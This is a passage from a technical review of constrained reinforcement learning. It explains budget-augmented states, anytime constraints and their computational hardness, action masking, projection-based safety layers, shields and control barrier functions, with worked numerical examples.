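instead of simple subtraction. Dividing by γ restates the balance in terms of the next step, so that the same formula applies at every step. With γ = 0.99, an agent that has 20 units and spends 5 has 15/0.99, or 15.15, left, because later spending counts for less. In the experiments γ was 1, which gives plain subtraction, and the wrapper divided b by B so that it started at 1.

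Sootla and colleagues prove that if n is infinite and some policy avoids the infinite charge, then the best policy for the wrapped environment is also the best policy that meets the budget with probability one. Training has to use a finite n. They show that as n grows, the best achievable value approaches the value for infinite n, but warn that in some settings the best policy may not converge to the one for infinite n. The theorem also describes the exact optimum, which a trained network only approximates.

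Replacing the reward makes the penalty more effective than an ordinary fine. Earlier, a single fine of 15 failed to protect the total budget because the agent kept collecting rewards afterward. Here the agent collects no more rewards in the episode once it is over the budget. Rewards in the spending problem are never negative and the agent can always spend 0, so any positive n makes every breach a bad choice. In the published formula, the penalty starts in the step after the budget runs out. This is harmless in an endless task, but in a ten-step episode a breach on the last step would go unpenalized. The designer of a fixed-length episode therefore has to penalize the breaching step as well.

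Sootla and colleagues applied their method to three standard algorithms and tested the resulting policies on a task of swinging up a pendulum, with five random seeds and 100 test episodes per policy. None of these policies exceeded the budget, but versions that used a multiplier exceeded it in some episodes, as did CPO. Sootla and colleagues describe their policies as safe with probability one, but 100 episodes without a breach rule out only breach rates above about 3%, at 95% confidence.

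On a double pendulum, the multiplier method and CPO met their limit on average, but with high costs from some starting positions and low costs from others. Wrapping TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that CPO extends, removed this pattern and gave the best overall results. On the more complex Safety Gym tasks, the wrapped version still exceeded the budget in a few episodes, and the other methods exceeded it in many more.

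To test what each part of the method contributes, they also kept the charge but hid the budget from the double-pendulum policy. Its costs fell well below the limit, and it performed much worse on the task. It acted cautiously, as the policy without b does in the spending problem. Hiding the budget made little difference on the simple pendulum, because all the test episodes started from nearly the same position. The amount left at any given time was about the same in each episode, so the policy had little to gain from seeing it.

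The size of n mattered less. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes that went over budget, but at 10,000 and 100,000 some overruns reappeared. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the task's ordinary costs were between 0 and 1. They acknowledge that their method does not prevent breaches during training and that they have not addressed problems with several budgets.

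### Exact solutions for anytime constraints

Sauté RL approximates its hard limit with a penalty. McMahan and Zhu keep the hard limit and study how much computation it takes to find the best policy that stays within it at every step.

An action with a rare, large cost shows why their result holds that policies for weaker constraints can break an anytime constraint by any amount. Suppose the budget is 20 and an action costs 1,000 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. Taking it once satisfies an expected-cost constraint, because its average cost is 10, and a chance constraint with δ = 0.05, because it exceeds the budget only 1% of the time. When the cost does occur, it exceeds the budget by 980. An action that costs 100,000 with probability 0.01% has the same average cost but can exceed the budget by 99,980.

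They also prove that a policy without access to past costs can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even in a problem with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose the first step costs either 0 or 20, with equal probability. In the second step, the agent can either stop or spend 20 to earn a large reward R. If it can see what the first step cost, it can go ahead whenever that was 0 and earn R/2 on average. If it can't, it must always stop and earns nothing, however large R is.

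The agent only needs to store the sum of its past costs, because the individual costs add no relevant information. In the spending problem, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to spend in the first nine steps, but the running total of a policy that stays within the budget can take only 21 values, from 0 to 20. A table of the best action for each combination of step, total, and condition (busy or quiet) needs at most 10 × 21 × 2 = 420 entries.

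McMahan and Zhu use the running total to turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one. They start from the first state with a total of zero and list the actions whose largest possible cost would still fit in the budget. Each of these actions leads to new pairs of state and total, and they repeat the procedure for those pairs until the last step. In the new problem, the agent can choose only from the listed actions, so no separate constraint is needed. Any standard planning or learning algorithm can solve it, and the solution is the best policy that satisfies the anytime constraint. The backward calculation that gave 21.8 in the spending problem is an example. An action that fits now can lead to a state where no action fits. Planning ahead avoids such actions, and if no policy can avoid them, the algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible.

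The best policy never has to randomise. If a policy chooses at random between two actions, both must be safe, so always taking the better one stays within the budget and earns at least as much. Under an expected budget, by contrast, the best policy often randomises, as the budgeted agent did.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Storing the running total adds little computation only if there are few possible totals. McMahan and Zhu prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

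The argument uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose items of different weights and values to pack the most value into a bag of limited capacity. Each step offers one item, and the agent either leaves it or takes it, earning its value as reward and incurring its weight as cost. The budget is the bag's capacity. Any policy that stays within the budget picks a set of items that fit, and the best policy picks the most valuable such set. Randomising can't help, so a fast general method for anytime constraints would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

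This is not a problem when costs are whole numbers and the budget is small, as in the spending problem. But with 15 items whose weights have many digits, nearly every one of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets can have a different total. McMahan and Zhu needed about a minute to solve problems of this size exactly, and each additional item roughly doubles the number of totals. If there are two budgets, such as money and time, just finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard.

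The algorithm gets around this by rounding. To allow an excess of at most ε over H steps, it rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H before adding it to the total. With ε = 1 and ten steps, a cost of 3.47 counts as 3.4. Rounding removes less than 0.1 per step, so the true total can't exceed the budget by more than ε. The rounded totals are never higher than the true ones, so every policy that satisfies the original budget remains available, and the solution earns at least as much as the best of them. Rounding also leaves few enough distinct totals for the algorithm to run in polynomial time, provided that no single cost is enormous relative to the problem or the budget. In the paper's tests, a version that allowed a 10% excess solved 100-step problems in about two seconds.

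An operator who can't accept any excess can run the same algorithm with a budget of B − ε. This keeps the total within B, but the reward is guaranteed only to match that of the best policy for the smaller budget. That policy can earn much less than the best policy for B, because the best possible reward can jump at particular budgets. In the last step of the spending problem, 5 units are worth 2.4 on average, while 4.99 are worth 1. In random knapsack problems with up to 50 items, the strict version earned nearly as much as the looser one even in the worst of ten trials, so such jumps may be uncommon in practice.

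McMahan's 2024 approximation algorithm for deterministic policies handles only one constraint at a time and does not cover chance constraints. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) removes both restrictions for problems with finitely many states. Its algorithm finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best policy satisfying the constraints, and exceeds each constraint by at most ε. It covers expected, chance and probability-one constraints, the anytime version of each, and problems that combine several types. McMahan's example is an autonomous vehicle that must never run out of fuel, has to limit its carbon dioxide emissions on average, and has to keep the risk of wear and tear low.

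The algorithm adds an artificial budget to the state and lets the policy choose the budgets for the possible next states, much as a budgeted MDP does. Choosing these budgets is a knapsack-like problem at every step, which rounding makes manageable. For a chance constraint, the small excess is over the permitted probability of a breach. Lower bounds in the same work show that no polynomial-time algorithm can do better in general unless P = NP. With continuous states, the reward may also fall short by ε.

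### Ending the episode when the budget runs out

Some methods enforce the budget by stopping the episode when the agent exceeds it. McMahan and Zhu point out that the agent still keeps the reward it earned before the stop, which gives it a reason to choose unsafe actions.

Suppose the spending agent has used all 20 units with five steps left. Under an anytime constraint, it can earn nothing more. If a breach only ends the episode, and the agent keeps the reward from that last purchase, it can wait for a busy step, spend 5 and collect 8. If no busy step comes, it can spend 1 in the final step. On average this earns

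8 × (1 − 0.8⁵) + 1 × 0.8⁵ = 5.7

That is exactly what it would earn with five more units in its budget. The threat of losing future rewards is weakest when the budget is nearly gone. In this problem, cancelling the reward for the purchase that exceeds the budget would remove the gain from overspending, and adding a small penalty would make overspending strictly worse.

### Policies for a budget chosen after training

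A policy that takes the remaining budget as an input can be used with different budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained double-pendulum policies with a budget of 60 and ran them with budgets of 40 and 80 by changing only the starting value of b. The policies performed about as well as ones trained for those budgets, though some episodes went over the limit. Training with starting budgets drawn at random from 5 to 100 reduced the number of such episodes.

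Recent methods have extended this flexibility to limits on average cost. In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) give the example of an autonomous car that could use one threshold on an empty highway and another in a crowded city. They collect experience under a few thresholds and learn to estimate future reward and cost for the ones in between. They then calculate a multiplier for each threshold, as in the method by Liu, Cen and colleagues, and train a single network on the results. Their error bound for the estimates shrinks as the number of training thresholds grows, but they derive it by assuming that the estimates split into one part for the state and action and another for the threshold. The threshold stays the same during an episode, so the policy receives the limit as input but not the cost accumulated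 so far.

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy only on recorded episodes. It builds on an approach in which a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to predict the recorded action at each step. The transformer's inputs include the reward and cost still to come in that episode. At run time, the operator replaces these with a desired reward and a permitted cost.

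The network learns to reproduce both the requested reward and the requested cost, although the operator wants as much reward as possible and only needs the cost to stay below a limit. Bai and colleagues show that the results can be far from the request if few recorded episodes match it. Their bound on this gap grows with 1/α + 2, where α is the lowest probability of the requested combination in the data. If α falls from 10% to 0.1%, this factor rises from 12 to 1,002.

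Suppose the recordings come from a spending agent that always spends 1 in quiet steps and 5 in busy ones. An episode with one busy step costs 14 and earns 17, and an episode with two costs 18 and earns 24. No recording earns 24 at a cost of 14, so the network has no example to imitate when asked for that combination. Bai and colleagues add an adjustable cost penalty and give more weight to recordings with a good balance of reward and cost. Their method did better than earlier ones on a standard benchmark, but its constraint still applies to the average cost.

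### Why the policy can still exceed the budget

Including the remaining budget b in the state lets the policy base its actions on b, but training must still discourage it from exceeding the limit. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises only the episodes that exceed the limit. This needs a lower penalty than charging for every unit of cost in every episode. For example, if the limit is 4, one route might have a cost of 3 and a reward of 3, and another a cost of 5 and a reward of 8. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost on both routes, the first is better when 3 − 3λ > 8 − 5λ, so λ must exceed 2.5. If the penalty applies only to the route over the limit, the first is better when 3 > 8 − 5λ, so λ must exceed only 1.

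In one of Jiang and colleagues' algorithms, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value without checking whether it fits in the remaining budget. They explicitly assume that the penalties will be enough to steer the agent away from actions that would exceed it. If the value estimates are wrong, the agent can overspend even though it can see how much of the budget is left.

Errors are most likely to matter when the remaining budget is close to the cost of an action. In a busy last step of the spending problem, the agent can earn 8 with 5 units left but only 1 with 4. If the network receives b as a fraction of 20, these two budgets become inputs of 0.25 and 0.20, and the 5-unit purchase must change from the best action to a forbidden one over that small difference. A neural network tends to smooth out such jumps unless it has seen many examples on both sides. Even a network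 that ranks the actions correctly can breach the budget if it samples from a softmax.

Seeing the remaining budget doesn't tell the policy what its next action will cost. Suppose an action costs 3 nine times out of ten and 8 otherwise. With 5 units left, its average cost of 3.5 is within the budget, but the action has a 10% chance of exceeding it. McMahan and Zhu's method would remove this action before the policy chooses, because its largest possible cost is more than the agent has left.

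## What does masking actions add?

A policy that takes its remaining budget as input can still choose an action that exceeds it. An action mask prevents this by giving forbidden actions zero probability before the policy chooses. If the designer knows how much of the budget each action uses, the agent can't exceed the limit, even at the start of training.

### How a mask changes the probabilities

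When the list of actions is finite, a mask replaces the policy network's score for each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all have a score of 1, so each has a probability of 0.25 after softmax. Masking the third action changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. In exact arithmetic the third probability would still be above zero, but e to the power of −100,000,000 is too small for a computer to store, so it rounds to zero.

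The mask also changes what the network learns. Policy-gradient algorithms raise the score of an action that led to a high reward and lower the scores of the alternatives. If the agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1, the scores change in proportion to these numbers:

| Probabilities used in the update | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (forbidden) | Action 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
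| Unmasked | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the forbidden action's original score doesn't change. The program uses a constant in its place, so changing the original score would not affect the probabilities.

The update with masking is an ordinary policy gradient for the masked policy, even though an outside rule interferes with the choice of action. Under the policy gradient theorem, these updates point, on average, in the direction that increases expected reward, provided the action probabilities are differentiable functions of the network's weights. Huang and Ontañón prove that masked probabilities meet this condition. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score alone or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable.

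This holds only if the update uses the same probabilities that produced the action. An easy programming mistake, which Huang and Ontañón call naive masking, is to sample from the masked probabilities but compute the update from the unmasked ones. In their example, every action earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn and the updates should average to zero. They do when computed from the masked probabilities, but using the unmasked ones raises each permitted action's score by 0.08 on average and lowers the forbidden action's score by 0.25. If every action earned −1 instead, the forbidden action's score would rise.

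### One mask for each kind of limit

A per-action mask removes every action that costs more than the limit ℓ. If costs are fixed, it removes the same actions at every step. A budget mask removes every action that costs more than the remaining budget b, so the list of permitted actions shrinks as the agent spends.

The per-action mask obviously enforces its limit, but it takes a short proof to show that the budget mask keeps the total within B. Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, state this result for their method, MINT, which includes the remaining budget in the policy's input and allows only actions whose cost fits within it. They assume that a zero-cost action is always available. The method also requires each action's cost to be known before the agent takes it.

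The proof is by induction. The remaining budget starts at B, which is not negative. Suppose the remaining budget b is not negative before some step. The free action fits within b, so the agent has at least one permitted action. Any permitted action costs at most b, so the budget left after it is not negative either. The remaining budget therefore never falls below zero, and the total cost never exceeds B.

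This argument doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds for a network that is untrained, has learned the wrong ranking of actions, or samples from a softmax. If there are several budgets, an action has to fit within all of them. Without an action that uses no budget, the agent could reach a step where no action fits, which is why McMahan and Zhu's method has to plan ahead.

### Masks in the spending problem

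The spending problem has a per-action limit of 2 and a total budget of 20. The table compares policies with and without masks:

| Mask | Policy | Average reward | Episodes over 20 | Episodes with an action over 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Spend 1 in quiet steps and 5 in busy ones | 24 | 32% | 89% |
| Per-action | Spend 1 at every step | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Budget | Spend 1 in quiet steps and 5 in busy ones, or the most that fits | 21.6 | 0% | 89% |
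| Budget | Best policy that sees b | 21.8 | 0% | 89% |

The per-action mask allows spending only 0 or 1 unit per action, which lowers the best average reward from 24 to 10. The budget mask keeps the total within 20 but permits a 5-unit purchase whenever at least 5 units are left, so it doesn't enforce the per-action limit. Adding the budget mask to the per-action mask would change nothing here, because ten 1-unit purchases can't exceed the budget of 20.

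Training with a price below 1 produces the policy in the third row, which does not take b as an input. With the budget mask added after training, it earns almost as much as the best policy that does take b as an input. In the previous section, the best policy that never exceeded 20 and did not take b as an input earned only 12.8. The mask closes most of that gap because it supplies the most useful fact about the budget, which is whether each purchase still fits.

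A budget mask keeps an agent within its budget but doesn't make it spend well. An agent that spent 5 units whenever it could would use up the budget in four steps, earn 9.6 on average and then have to spend nothing for the rest of the episode.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game on a square map. The agent has a base and one worker. The agent earns 1 point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker returns it to the base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps.

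To give an order, the agent fills in eight fields, including the location of the unit to command, the type of action, its direction and the location of any unit to attack. Usually only two locations contain a unit the agent can usefully command. A random choice of location is therefore valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map, but only 0.35% of the time on a 24×24 map.

They trained agents for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. Some agents had a mask, and others paid a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid order. The table shows the average return over the last ten episodes, for four random seeds:

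| Method | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Penalty of 0 | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Penalty of 0.1 | 30 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mask in training, then removed | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |
| Naive mask | 59.61 | 40 | 40 | 38.5 |

The masked agents reached a return of 40 on every map, after 9% to 18% of their training. Only one penalty matched this, and only on the smallest map. The masked agents also found their first reward much sooner, within about 250 to 400 steps. On the 10×10 map, the other agents took roughly 8,000 to 17,000 steps, depending on the penalty.

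The agents without masks failed on the larger maps for reasons that depended on the penalty. With a penalty of 0, they chose a location with no unit of their own in more than 185 of the 200 steps, so they rarely had a chance to learn anything useful. With a positive penalty, they nearly always chose a valid unit but still harvested almost nothing, because they learned to avoid the penalty before they learned to harvest. On the 10×10 map with a penalty of 0.1, for example, they made no invalid choices of unit and earned no reward. The exception was the 24×24 map with a penalty of 1, where they still made about 50 invalid choices per episode.

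Agents trained with the naive mask earned high returns, and on the smallest map they even learned to cross to the other side for more resources. But they needed 12% of training to reach a return of 40 on the 4×4 map and 49% on the 24×24 map. Their policies also changed much more from one update to the next than those of any other agents, and Huang and Ontañón expect this to cause problems on harder tasks.

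The mask in this experiment covered only the acting unit and the attack target, so a masked agent could still send its worker to harvest from an empty square. The counts of invalid choices cover only the choice of unit. The experiment therefore measures how much a partial mask helps learning, not whether masked agents avoid every kind of invalid order.

The μRTS results may not carry over to limits on spending. An invalid order in μRTS has no effect, so removing it loses nothing and leaves more steps for useful exploration. A 5-unit purchase, however, can be useful, earning 8 in a busy step. The per-action mask in the spending problem also removes only one action in three, while a mask in μRTS can remove hundreds of locations on a large map. A designer would use the spending mask mainly to guarantee that no purchase exceeds the limit, since it would save the agent little exploration.

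### Can a policy learn to do without its mask?

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, returns fell to between 17 and 34. The agents chose an invalid unit in 81 to 166 steps per episode, depending on the map. On the three larger maps, these agents still did far better than agents trained with penalties.

The zero in the gradient helps to explain this, because training with a mask never directly lowers the score of a forbidden action. Suppose the three actions in the spending problem start with scores of 0, and masked training moves the scores for spending 0 and 1 to −2.5 and 2.5. The 5-unit action still has a score of 0, so without the mask the agent would choose it 7.5% of the time. In a neural network, actions share weights, so training the other scores may also raise or lower this one.

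Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, try to teach the network the rules as well. Their agent schedules jobs on factory machines, using a formal model of the factory that lists which actions are valid at each moment. Besides ordinary masking, they propose a "gradient-based" version that adds this term to the training loss:

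λ × (sum of the probabilities of all invalid actions)

This term lowers the probabilities of invalid actions in every state the agent visits, even if the agent has never tried them, whereas a penalty in the reward works only after the agent has tried an invalid action. But the term is still a penalty and not a mask, so its effect weakens as the probabilities fall and never makes them exactly zero.

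Lassoued and colleagues compared ordinary masking with no masking on a problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. Reward rose steadily over five million steps with the mask. Without it, the simulator replaced each invalid choice with a random valid one, and reward fluctuated and ended lower. They did not report separate results for the gradient-based version, so it is unclear whether a network trained that way could work without a mask.

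The ordinary mask was kept for machine breakdowns, because a breakdown is an outside event, not a rule the agent could learn. When a machine fails, the mask removes the actions that use it, and the agent chooses the best remaining action. An operator could also use the mask to lower a per-action limit without retraining the agent, although the agent would not have trained under the new limit.

Masking scores is harder with language models, because an answer consists of many tokens and the network doesn't produce one score per possible action. In VAM, the chess system described earlier, Zhang and colleagues write the mask into the prompt as a list of permitted moves. A program then checks the model's answer against the list, and an answer without a permitted move ends the attempt and incurs the fixed penalty. Because VAM doesn't alter the model's token probabilities, the update uses the same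 probabilities that produced the answer, which avoids the mismatch of naive masking.

Their mask is mainly meant to make the model try different moves. The target move in each position is the one a chess engine rates highest. If a batch of answers does not include it, the program deletes the moves already tried from the list and prompts the model again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the model chooses one of two moves 90% of the time and the target 1% of the time. With those two moves deleted, the target's share would rise to 10% if the other moves kept their relative probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report that this improved both puzzle solving and full games against an engine. But the list is only an instruction, and the model can still name a move that isn't on it. To enforce the limit, a program has to reject such answers before they take effect.

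### Learning to spend a small budget

A hard budget can make a task more difficult to learn. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) study a company that can switch off its air conditioning at most three times a day to keep its electricity use below a threshold. The day has 96 periods of 15 minutes. In the terms used here, the budget is 3 and each switch-off uses 1 of it. The agent sees how many switch-offs it has left, the consumption in the last period and a forecast for the next one. Its only reward comes at the end of the day and is 1 if consumption stayed below the threshold of 1.24 throughout and −1 otherwise.

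After a million training steps, agents without a mask failed on all 100 test days, even with perfect forecasts. Early exploration probably explains much of this. An agent that switches off at random half the time uses up its budget after six periods (an hour and a half) on average, so it has nothing left for the peak.

Stappert and colleagues then added a mask that allowed a switch-off only when the forecast was above a set level. With a level of 0.6 or lower, the agents still failed every time. With a level of 1.0 or 1.2 and perfect forecasts, they succeeded every time. The mask preserved the budget until it was useful, but setting the level at 1.2 almost gives the agents the answer, since the threshold is 1.24. Much of the success is therefore due to the designer's knowledge of the problem.

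MINT addresses the same difficulty by changing the structure of the policy. At each step, one network chooses between doing nothing, an intervention with an immediate effect and one whose effect persists. Others decide how strong the intervention should be. Mguni and colleagues compared it with a policy that set both kinds of intervention at once, on a version of the HalfCheetah runner with 1,000 steps per episode. Both policies saw the remaining budget and had the same hard limit:

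| Budget | MINT: average return | Comparison policy: average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 34.3 | 19.1 |
| 200 | 196.5 | 29.4 |

Neither policy exceeded a budget. The comparison policy used 2 units every time it acted, so it could act at only half as many steps. MINT had the higher average at all three budgets, but with five training runs each, no individual difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Because the hard limit applied to both policies, these results compare how well the policies used their budgets and do not measure the effect of masking.

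A simulation of insulin dosing for a diabetic patient comes closer to testing the limit itself. The budget was 40 for a day of 288 steps. Mguni and colleagues removed the hard limit, hid the remaining budget and applied a penalty of 0.1 per unit instead. The agent then made 82.6 interventions per day, compared with 40 for MINT with the hard limit, and kept the patient's glucose in the target range for 96.7% of the day instead of 91.0%. They tried only one penalty weight, so a larger penalty might have reduced the number of interventions. The comparison also used only one random seed and changed the policy's input at the same time as the limit.

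Mguni and colleagues also tested two constrained training algorithms, CPO and PPO with a multiplier, which kept glucose in range for only 11% to 12% of the day. But ordinary PPO did about as badly, and all three made far fewer updates than MINT from the same number of simulation steps, so they do not conclude that constrained training can't do the task.

In this simulation, a wrapper around the environment enforced the budget by replacing any proposed intervention that would exceed it with no intervention. This makes the wrapper a shield rather than a mask on the policy's scores. The induction proof still applies because it concerns only the actions that take effect. The wrapper blocked proposals for budget reasons in 14% of steps with MINT and in 51% with the comparison policy. A policy that needs correcting this often has not learned when to save its budget, even though it never exceeds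 the limit.

The guarantee also covers only the cost that the program records. The comparison policy averaged 43.8 interventions per day without a recorded breach, apparently because a step with both kinds of intervention counted only once towards the budget. The penalised agent exceeded the budget by either count, since its persistent interventions alone numbered 52.8.

### When a mask removes the best action

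Any mask that changes the best policy reduces the reward. If the per-action limit of 2 in the spending problem is a real requirement, no other method that enforces it could avoid the loss of 14 in reward. If the designer chose 2 only because it seemed sensible, the loss is unnecessary.

Stappert and colleagues found both good and bad results when they used masks to impose rules of thumb. In one task, an agent rearranges cars in a buffer before painting so that the paint shop changes colour as rarely as possible. Some of the masks force moves that are provably optimal whenever they are available, such as releasing a car that matches the current colour. Another imposes a plausible storage rule that they could not prove optimal. With the largest buffer, agents trained with all the masks needed about half as many colour changes as agents that received only a penalty of 10 for invalid moves. With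 the smallest buffer, the masks made almost no difference.

In an inventory task, the agent decides how much stock to order, and the masks allow only orders close to, or at least as large as, those of a standard rule. The rule aims for a fixed total of stock in hand and on order, and it becomes optimal as the cost of losing a sale grows very large. When a lost sale cost four times as much as holding an item for one period, the masks reduced total costs by 2% to 5%. When the two costs were equal, the masks ruled out orders that the better policy required, and total costs rose by about 4% with fixed delivery times and by 9% to 16% with random ones.

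Errors in the information behind a mask can have a similar effect. In the air-conditioning task, suppose consumption will reach 1.3 and forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 40% of the time, the forecast will be below 1.2 and the mask will block a switch-off that the company needs. With errors this large, agents with the 1.2 mask succeeded on 34% of days, compared with 100% when forecasts were perfect. Part of that drop would have occurred without the mask, because poor forecasts also mislead the agent.

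A masked agent can't discover such mistakes by itself, because it never tries the forbidden actions. If the reward for a 5-unit purchase in a busy step rose from 8 to 16, the unrestricted policy would earn 40 on average instead of 24. The agent with the per-action mask would still earn 10, and its records would not show the change. An agent that was still learning under a fine of 8 would start to breach the limit, which is a failure, but one the designer could see. A designer who has a simulator can safely measure how much reward is lost to the mask by training a second agent there without it and comparing the two agents' rewards.

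## What if a breach cannot be ruled out by checking one action?

The masks in the previous section rely on a short list of actions, known costs and a zero-cost action that is always available. Many systems lack at least one of these. A robot's controls can take any value in a range, and a permitted move can leave the robot with no permitted next move. Costs may be random, or the designer may not know which actions are permitted. Methods for these cases need more information than a simple mask does, and most of their guarantees fail if that information is wrong.

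### Actions on a continuous scale

A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so a program can't check them one by one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) groups the alternatives into three types. Replacement swaps a forbidden action for a random permitted one or a fixed fallback. Projection swaps a forbidden action for the nearest permitted one. A continuous mask rescales the policy's whole range of outputs to fit inside the permitted set.

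Suppose a policy can steer from −30 to 30 degrees, only angles from −10 to 10 are permitted, and the fallback is to go straight:

| Policy's output | Replacement | Projection | Continuous mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 15 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The mask divides every angle by three, even those already permitted. The version Krasowski and colleagues propose requires both ranges to have the same centre. If angles from −10 to 20 were permitted, the mask could use only −10 to 10 and would lose a third of the permitted range.

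For projection, the program has to know where the permitted set ends. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn this from recorded data. They consider systems such as data-centre cooling, where a reading like temperature must stay below a limit C. A small neural network takes the current state as input and estimates g, the effect of each control on the reading. For a list of control settings a, the prediction is

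next reading ≈ current reading + g·a

A "safety layer" after the policy network then makes the smallest change to the proposed action μ that keeps the predicted reading within C. If only one limit requires a correction, the solution is

λ = max(0, (current reading + g·μ − C)/(g·g))

corrected action = μ − λg

Here λ is again a multiplier, but the program recalculates it at every step. Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 27, and two machines add 1 and 2 degrees per unit of power. The policy outputs 2 units for the first machine and 1.5 for the second, which gives a predicted temperature of 29. The excess is 2 and g·g is 1 + 4 = 5, so λ is 2/5 = 0.4. The layer lowers the settings by 0.4 and 0.8, to 1.6 and 0.7, which brings the prediction down to 27.

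The correction stops exactly at the predicted limit, so any underestimate causes a breach. If the second machine actually adds 2.2 degrees per unit, the temperature reaches 27.14. Dalal and colleagues therefore start correcting a little before the real limit. This margin also allows for inertia, since a fast-moving object can't stop in one step. If two limits require corrections at once, the formula may prevent one breach but not the other.

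The layer was tested on four simulated tasks, in which an agent steers a ball inside a boundary or flies a spaceship between walls. With the layer, no breaches occurred in any of the ten training runs per task. Without it, agents penalized for approaching the boundary still crossed it in a significant share of episodes, at all six margins tried. On the spaceship tasks, only agents with the layer learned to reach the target. But the network that estimates g first needed 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, which could also end in a breach. No theorem bounds the network's errors, so these results don't guarantee that the layer will prevent every breach.

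Projection also hides information from the learner. In the steering example, 11 and 30 degrees both become 10 and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell from the reward that 11 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare treating the projection as part of the environment with building it into the policy, so that the training gradient passes through it. Aliasing did more harm when the projection was built into the policy, because changing 30 to 29 doesn't change the executed action and so produces no gradient.

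A penalty proportional to the correction restores the missing signal. At 0.1 per degree, a proposal of 30 degrees would receive a penalty of 2, and a proposal of 11 degrees only 0.1. With suitable remedies of this kind, building the projection into the policy worked as well as the alternative or better. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the permitted set is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted actions is also permitted. Otherwise, there may be more than one nearest permitted action.

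Krasowski and colleagues compared all three types on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. Every method kept the system safe. Replacement, the simplest method, performed best on average, and adding a penalty for each intervention improved training further. Two control tasks are a narrow basis for a ranking, and a mask that wasn't confined to a centred range might have done better.

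Grams (2023) reports in *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* that an earlier version of the same study found no difference in final performance, except that PPO did worse when it learned from the substituted action instead of its own proposal. In Grams's own experiments, obstacles split a drone's permitted directions into separate intervals, so the nearest permitted direction may lead around the wrong side of an obstacle. Only a mask over a discrete list of directions worked well for policies trained without obstacles. When policies were trained with obstacles, the best choice among projection, masking and a new method depended on the task.

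### When a permitted action leads to a dead end

Suppose an episode has two steps and a per-action limit of 2. The agent starts in state A and can move to B or C, and each move costs 1. The only action in B costs 5, and the only action in C costs 1. A mask that compares each action's cost with the limit permits both moves from A. But if the agent moves to B, it can't avoid a breach on the next step, so B is a dead-end state.

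A program can find dead ends by working backwards. It marks every state in which all actions breach the limit, then forbids any action that could lead to a marked state. If this leaves another state without a permitted action, it marks that state too, and continues until nothing changes. In the example, it marks B and forbids the move from A to B. The remaining states, A and C, form a safe set in which the agent always has a permitted action that keeps it there.

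A shield can enforce this result while the agent runs. In a 2018 design by Alshiekh and colleagues, the designer writes the safety rules as logical formulas about sequences of events, and a program works out in advance which actions satisfy them. The agent then submits a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. Krasowski and colleagues note that preparation time grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method suits only small problems.

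In a continuous system, the designer can describe the safe set with a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The shield permits only actions under which h falls no faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. Suppose h is a vehicle's distance from a wall and the multiple is 0.5 per second. The vehicle may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is one metre away, so it never reaches the wall.

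This choice of h assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so h has to be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Suitable functions are hard to find in general, especially when obstacles move.

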